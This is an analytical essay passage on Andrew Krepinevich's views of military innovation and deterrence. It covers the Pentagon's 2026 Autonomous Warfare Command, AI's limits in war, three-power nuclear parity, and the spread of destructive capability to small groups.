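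Krepinevich told the committee that any plan for a war with China involves too many variables to get right. "We know we are going to be wrong," he said. All four of his successful militaries found flaws in battle. British range-finding performed poorly at Jutland, carriers were much less effective at night, and the Air Force could not reliably catch mobile targets in 1991. He concludes that a military needs the best concept it can get and the ability to fix it quickly once war begins. This is sensible, but it shifts much of the emphasis from peacetime vision to wartime adaptation, which was not the main focus of the four cases.

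The political scientist Stephen Biddle, a different kind of sceptic, explains success in land battle by what he calls the modern system, the methods of dispersal, cover and combined arms that armies worked out during the First World War to survive heavy firepower. According to the course notes, he warns against giving technology too much credit for battlefield results. Krepinevich agrees that technology alone is not enough but thinks a new way of fighting can still replace the old one. The war in Ukraine gives Biddle some support, because infantry there still has to disperse and dig in. His theory applies less to aircraft carriers, because a fleet at sea cannot dig in.

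### The charge against the US military

Krepinevich judges that the American armed forces don't meet his conditions. Todd quotes him as saying that their efforts "exhibit few, if any, of the characteristics" of militaries that succeed in turning new technology into advantage. The course notes list his reasons: abstract concepts written by consensus, repeated fresh starts, short tours for senior officers, slow purchasing, and too few joint exercises against a real contingency. He warns that without a concept, the Pentagon runs on "program momentum" and keeps buying whatever is already in the production pipeline.

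Krepinevich wants the military to start from concrete problems. The main one is how to defend the First Island Chain against China. He told the committee that until the Pentagon decides how to do this, it cannot know what to ask of industry. Another problem is how to keep open the sea and air routes to allies and trading partners without resorting to nuclear weapons. He would then test competing solutions in exercises, avoid large production runs until the results are known, and leave some leaders in place for up to ten years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts* quotes his complaint about assigning an officer "for two years to do a 10-year job".

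Krepinevich has a stake in this criticism because he has his own plan for the island chain, Archipelagic Defense, and published a second version of it in 2023. That does not make the criticism wrong, but others can apply the same test and reach different answers. Todd, who works for the Air Force's bomber command and admits to a bias, concludes that the Air Force is buying too many short-range fighters. Overy points out that the United States may need several concepts at once, for East Asia and for Europe, which is a more complicated task than Fisher's. The Marine Corps did choose a direction in its Force Design 2030 plan, and Huminski finds it ironic that the Corps then drew the fiercest criticism of any service.

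The United States may also lack the second-move advantage. Britain had it because its yards could build ships faster than anyone else's. Arthur Herman told the same hearing that the American defence industry was in crisis and that the Chinese were now taking other people's inventions and scaling them up, which would make it too risky for the United States to wait and see.

### Does war suit AI?

Jon Lindsay (2023) raises a difficulty that a good concept might not remove. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Modern AI automates prediction, by which Lindsay means filling in missing information of any kind, from classifying an image to drafting a text. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgment about goals become more valuable. Companies can get both because they work under law, with common technical standards and fairly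 stable expectations. In war, the enemy hides or fakes the data, each war differs from the last, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning and finds that only one, a tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war. Another condition is that the thing a system has learned does not change quickly, and AI may make this harder to meet if it speeds up war. He expects the best military uses to be in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, where the work resembles civilian work.

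Parts of this argument are out of date. Lindsay listed long chains of reasoning as a weakness of AI, but current systems handle them well. The United States has also used AI to help rank targets in Iran, which is much closer to combat than personnel work. But better reasoning cannot supply data from a major naval war that has not happened. Exercises provide some data, but it comes from friendly forces playing the enemy.

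Lindsay supports Krepinevich on organisation. He writes that militaries will need new decision processes, organisational models and operational concepts to exploit automated prediction, which is close to the argument of *The Origins of Victory*. But he expects a smaller advantage than the book does. A military could take all seven steps and still find that AI mainly improves its supply system, because the software will not get what it needs on the battlefield.

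CSET examined AI with the same four elements that Krepinevich uses. It found fast but uneven technical progress, some new systems, and hardly any change in operations or organisation in either the United States or China. It judged a near-term revolution unlikely. Michael Horowitz says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that he would rather drop the label, because arguments about what "revolutionary" meant dominated the debate of the 1990s. He still considers the present changes substantial.

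### The Autonomous Warfare Command

CSET's finding that neither country had reorganised its forces around AI is going out of date. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the English victory of 1415. Hegseth credited that victory to a new technology, the longbow, but the English had already won with it at Crécy 69 years earlier.

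Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November. Under the memo, the project was to instruct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December, confer with Congress about powers over purchasing and other matters by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

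The United States, then, has started on speed and organisation. Each service will also get a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) puts the budget request for autonomous warfare at $54.6 billion, a rise of 24,000 per cent, which implies about $230 million the year before. Whether this amounts to hedging depends on whether the Pentagon spends the money on many small trials or on a few enormous orders of drones that are soon obsolete.

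The plan looks weakest on the first two steps. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", with no enemy, region or campaign specified. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the command is meant to deal with an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. That is a real problem, but it concerns how the military buys equipment, whereas Krepinevich asks for a problem in how it fights. The Pentagon may have better answers in secret war plans that would not appear in a one-page memo.

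The mission statement contains a new measure of effectiveness, "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy lose or spend more than one's own weapons cost. This is reasonable for cheap drones used against expensive missiles, but it could mislead in the Pacific, where even a very cheap drone is useless if it cannot reach its target. This is why Krepinevich puts defining the problem before choosing the measure. The reported milestones also include no exercises.

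David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, makes much the same complaint about concepts. In September he said the United States had yet to develop the "revolutionary new concept of warfare" that its technology requires (The National, 2026). In October he praised the new command but called for urgent institutional change, according to *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026). The changes he listed in the UK Defence Journal include the organisation of forces, education, training, procurement and recruitment, all to be made at the same time.

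Krepinevich's history suggests starting smaller, as Germany did with its panzer divisions and the United States did with its first carriers. Even that could be slow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that mass production of autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, that no such alternatives exist yet, and that using the drones fully would mean redesigning doctrine, training and supply.

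The command has no permanent commander yet, so it is not known how long one will serve. A commander who takes over in early 2027 and serves the usual two to four years will leave between 2029 and 2031, while one who served as long as Moffett did would stay until 2039.

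## Deterrence and the spread of destructive power

Armed forces are also supposed to prevent wars, and Krepinevich thinks this is becoming harder. He made the case in *The Eroding Balance of Terror*, an essay in the January/February 2019 issue of Foreign Affairs. The essay is mainly about nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the psychology of leaders. It mentions AI only twice, once as a source of danger and once as a possible help.

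A country can discourage an attack by making it likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by making the attacker lose more than it could gain (deterrence by punishment). Both depend on the attacker's estimate of the losses, gains and risks, so an overly optimistic attacker may go ahead even when the defence is strong.

### Why deterrence may be weakening

After the 1991 Gulf War, Russian theorists feared that the United States could destroy much of Russia's nuclear arsenal with precise conventional weapons. Russia could retaliate with whatever survived, but American missile defences might stop some of it, and the American nuclear reply would destroy Russia as a functioning society. According to Krepinevich, Russia responded by designing very low-yield nuclear weapons and planning to use them if its arsenal was in danger or it was losing a conventional war. Chinese leaders have hinted at a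 similar view of weapons whose electromagnetic pulse disables electronics. Many American leaders still think nuclear weapons serve only to deter other nuclear weapons, so they could enter a war expecting it to stay conventional when their enemy is prepared to use nuclear weapons.

Cyberattacks could make a surprise attack more tempting by blinding the defender. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syrian air defences never fired at the Israeli aircraft, none of which were stealthy. Some people suspect a cyberattack, and Krepinevich is inclined to agree. Even if they are wrong, deterrence could suffer, because a government that believes it can blind its rival will expect fewer losses from striking first.

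Several of today's nuclear rivals are also much closer together than the United States and the Soviet Union were, so their missiles would arrive sooner. A government that fears losing its weapons within minutes may keep them on constant alert or allow lower-ranking commanders to launch them. This makes retaliation more certain, but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. In the Hudson Institute study *The Decline of Deterrence*, Krepinevich points out that a single commander more willing to take risks than the leader is enough to weaken deterrence.

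Krepinevich thinks attack is easier than defence in space, in computer networks and on the seabed, where victims also struggle to identify their attackers quickly. Suppose a country would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 50 if the victim retaliated. If the victim identifies the attacker nine times out of ten, the expected loss is 45, which exceeds the gain. At one time in ten, the expected loss is only 5, so the attack is worthwhile even though the threatened punishment is just as severe.

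Krepinevich first discusses AI in his essay as a source of uncertainty. Major powers have not fought each other since 1945, so nobody really knows how their forces compare. He thinks the uncertainty is even greater for capabilities that use AI, new biological agents, lasers, hypersonic speed or robotics, few of which have been thoroughly tested in battle. Two opposing governments could therefore each expect to win a war. The 2026 war on Iran has since shown America's rivals some of what its AI can do, but only against a much weaker enemy.

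Krepinevich is more hopeful in the second mention, where he thinks AI and "big data" may eventually help identify attackers quickly. In the example above, that would move the odds back towards nine in ten. The summary of his longer study recommends better human and signals intelligence for the same purpose and does not mention AI.

Much of the essay concerns how leaders think. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people will risk more to keep what they have than to gain something of equal value. This should favour deterrence, unless both sides believe they are defending what is theirs. This can happen because people soon come to think of new gains as their own but keep resenting old losses. In 1941 Japan regarded its conquests in East Asia as its own and the American embargo as an attempt to take them away, while the Americans still treated the situation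 before the invasions as the status quo. Krepinevich sees the same pattern in the South China Sea, where China has fortified disputed territory and the United States and its allies do not accept the result.

He adds that political leaders tend to be overconfident, dictators perhaps most of all, and that people turn down useful deals they consider unfair. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev held out for the removal of American missiles from Turkey, although they made little difference to the nuclear balance.

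But leaders were surely just as proud and overconfident in 1962 as in 2019, so their psychology cannot explain why deterrence is declining. Their pride and overconfidence may mean that deterrence was always weaker than people thought. Krepinevich also concedes in the longer study that nobody can prove deterrence kept the peace after 1945, which makes its erosion just as hard to measure. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) also reports that deterrence is eroding, but this is expert judgment, not an independent measurement.

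### Three powers cannot all have parity

Krepinevich's strongest argument is that two rivals can have parity, meaning arsenals of equal size, but three cannot each match the other two combined. If the three arsenals have sizes A, B and C, this would require A ≥ B + C, B ≥ A + C and C ≥ A + B. Adding these conditions gives A + B + C ≥ 2(A + B + C), which is possible only if nobody has any weapons.

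New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If China deployed 1,550 too, the United States would face 3,100 and might want as many itself. Krepinevich (2022) describes this first step of an arms race in *The New Nuclear Age*, an essay in the May/June issue of Foreign Affairs. He wrote it after satellite images showed China building 230 missile silos. If the United States built up to 3,100, Russia and China would each face 4,650. If both then matched that number, the United States would face 9,300.

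A country can retaliate without parity, though. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Krepinevich assumes that 400 weapons from an arsenal of 1,550, or about 26 per cent, would survive a surprise attack. Deterring two such rivals would take 800 surviving weapons, which at the same survival rate would require an arsenal of 3,100.

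All three powers could meet this requirement at once, because it depends on how many weapons survive, not on who has the most. If 52 per cent survived an attack by one rival, 1,550 weapons would be enough to leave 800. Krepinevich himself suggests raising the survival rate by putting a single warhead on each land-based missile. An attacker needs at least two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. If missiles carry ten warheads each, 1,550 warheads fit in 155 silos, and 310 attacking warheads could destroy them all. With one warhead per silo, the attacker would need 3,100. An attacker with only 1,550 would use them all to destroy about 775 silos. Submarines are also hard to find on patrol, though they are easy targets in port. New American land-based missiles will carry one warhead, but China and Russia have been putting more on theirs.

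Krepinevich disagrees with the argument that a third power might make everyone more careful because a country that uses up weapons on one rival exposes itself to the other. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two gunfighters who each fear being second to draw. A country that expects an attack is choosing between hitting first and being hit first, and being hit would also leave it exposed to the third power. He is right once a government is convinced that an attack is coming, but until then the third power is still a reason to hold back.

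Parity matters more for alliances. The United States promises to protect countries such as Japan, South Korea and Germany with its nuclear weapons, and they may trust that promise less if Washington has to reserve some of those weapons for a second great rival. Some might give in to Chinese or Russian pressure or build their own bombs. Krepinevich notes that *weishe*, the Chinese term for deterrence, also covers forcing a rival to act, which suggests that China might use its larger arsenal to pressure other countries as well as to protect itself.

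He also worries that low limits make it easier for India or Pakistan to join the top rank. He suggests that all three great powers could respond by building much larger arsenals, perhaps 6,000 deployed weapons each. That would make the top rank harder to reach, but each country would have nearly four times as many weapons to keep safe from accident and theft.

China is still well short of parity. In 2019 Krepinevich put its arsenal at roughly 300 weapons. The Arms Control Association reports a more recent US estimate in the low 600s, with production slower than in previous years. *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) cites US government assessments that the stockpile has almost tripled since 2019, which implies a 2019 total closer to 200 than 300. To reach the 1,000 weapons that US intelligence had forecast for 2030, China would need to add very roughly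 80 to 100 a year.

Krepinevich has become less sure that China can easily expand its nuclear arsenal. In 2019 he wrote that China had enough fissile material for several hundred new weapons a year. In *Lighting the Path Ahead*, a study the Hudson Institute published in January 2026, he treats a shortage of this material as a constraint on China, though he still expects it to match American and Russian deployed strategic forces by the mid-2030s.

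The 1,550 limit is also no longer effective. The Hudson Institute's *Peace through Strength* notes that Russia had already announced it would no longer observe New START, which was due to expire in February 2026. Nobody can now confidently verify that Russia is staying within the limit.

### A long war without nuclear weapons

In *The Big One*, published in Foreign Affairs at the start of 2024, Krepinevich is more optimistic about nuclear restraint. He sees strong reasons to think a war between the United States and China would stay conventional, because the fear of mutual destruction would persist after the shooting began. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, Israel did not use them in 1973, and Russia has not used them in Ukraine.

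This restraint could make the war last longer. A quick, crushing victory would risk a nuclear reply, so each side would try to exhaust the other by imposing blockades, cutting undersea cables and fighting in distant regions. They might prefer attacks whose effects can be reversed, such as jamming a satellite signal instead of bombing the ground station. To deter such a war, the United States would have to convince China that it could keep fighting for years, and Krepinevich thinks it lacks the factories for that.

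None of his examples is a war between two great nuclear powers, because there has never been one. He also mentions a way restraint could fail. If China's conventional missiles were wrecking American air bases, the United States might strike the launch sites and hit nuclear missiles stored alongside them.

Krepinevich's 2022 essay is hard to square with some of his other work. In 2019 he warned that Chinese leaders might be quicker to use nuclear weapons than Americans expect. In one scenario in the 2026 study, China uses several dozen low-yield and electromagnetic-pulse weapons to seize Taiwan, though he says his scenarios are not predictions. In 2024 he wrote that China's arsenal, a fraction of the American one, was already large enough to retaliate and bring about mutual destruction. If so, parity adds less to deterrence between the two countries than the 2022 essay suggests.

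AI plays almost no part in this. Neither of the later Foreign Affairs essays mentions it, and the 2026 study does not list it among the main drivers of nuclear competition.

### Could AI expose nuclear forces?

Krepinevich's whole argument depends on the ability to retaliate, which others think AI could threaten. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country well ahead in AI could then afford the forces for a disarming first strike, and its rivals could not build countermeasures in time.

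In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such a strike would work. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder targets. Underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly. Tracking submarines would also take so many sensors that better batteries and smaller electronics would matter as well as AI.

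These objections are good against present equipment but weaker against the Foundation's forecast, in which AI itself brings about the missing improvements in hardware. Horowitz accepts that faster progress would increase the danger. In one survey he uses to show disagreement about the pace, AI researchers in 2017 expected, on average, to wait about 45 years for AI that could do mathematical research itself, but it took less than ten. Still, proving theorems is very different from covering an ocean with sensors, and nobody has yet demonstrated a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware.

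The attacker would also need near-perfect results. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would survive. That is far below McNamara's 400, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting 30 nuclear explosions on its cities in exchange for victory.

Horowitz's main argument is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI. A state that fears losing its weapons might automate its warning system or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find this more tempting than countries with secure forces.

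Cold War history shows why automated warning is dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Engineers would have to train an AI warning system mostly on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones, and a future officer might trust it too much to overrule it. But a system that reliably detected launches sooner would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects people to trust new systems too much at first, then too little, and eventually about the right amount. He says there is not yet evidence to test any of this.

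If Horowitz is right, China's nuclear build-up affects AI risk differently in different countries. A larger arsenal should make Chinese leaders more confident that they could retaliate, and so less inclined to automate. It may have the opposite effect in India, and perhaps in Russia and the United States. Krepinevich considers only the build-up's nuclear consequences.

Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that AI is unlikely to have a uniform effect on deterrence. Deterrence requires a credible threat and a credible promise not to carry it out if the other side holds back. An autonomous weapon may make the threat more believable but the promise less so, because the rival cannot be sure that anyone could call the weapon off. A government that hides how its AI works will also find it difficult to deter rivals with it. Lonergan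 also cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help with deception and so make nuclear forces harder to find. That would protect a country's ability to retaliate, but it would also make governments less sure of each other's strength, which worried Krepinevich in 2019.

### The democratization of destruction

So far the attackers have been states, which have cities and industries to lose. Krepinevich calls the spread of destructive power to small states and groups the "democratization of destruction." In *The Decline of Deterrence* he argues that groups are especially hard to deter by punishment because they have little or nothing to retaliate against. Some, such as cults that want to bring about the end of the world, may even welcome their own deaths, so only denial can work against them.

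This limits how much AI can help deterrence by tracing attacks, as he hoped it would. Better tracing should worry a government that wants to avoid retaliation or a criminal who wants to avoid prison, but it will not deter people who want the world to know they did it.

Drones, cyber tools and gene editing each make it cheaper to cause serious harm. A cheap drone can hit a chosen target that once required an aircraft or an expensive missile, as in the war on Iran. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one skilled programmer can equip many unskilled attackers. Gene editing makes it cheaper to alter living things. AI can reduce the skill needed to use all three.

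More attackers also mean more chances for a disaster. Suppose each group with the means has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent a year. With a thousand, it is about 63 per cent, even though no group has become more dangerous.

Denial works even if nobody identifies the attacker. An organisation that fixes known flaws in its software and keeps backups can stop or recover from many cheap cyberattacks. Krepinevich's view that cyberspace favours the attacker may therefore partly reflect how many organisations neglect basic security. Those organisations are still easy targets, but they could improve their defences.

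The threat from biological weapons is more worrying and harder to judge. AI can explain methods that once took years of training to understand, but a group would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and would have to avoid attention throughout. Researchers can test how well AI answers questions or helps with harmless laboratory work, but they cannot safely test what matters most, whether it would enable a novice to complete an attack.

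A contagious disease could also spread back to the country that released it, which gives most governments a strong reason not to use one. That risk would not deter a group that wants to end the world, so defence against such a group has to rely on denial: checks on who orders dangerous genetic material, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines and treatments that limit the harm.
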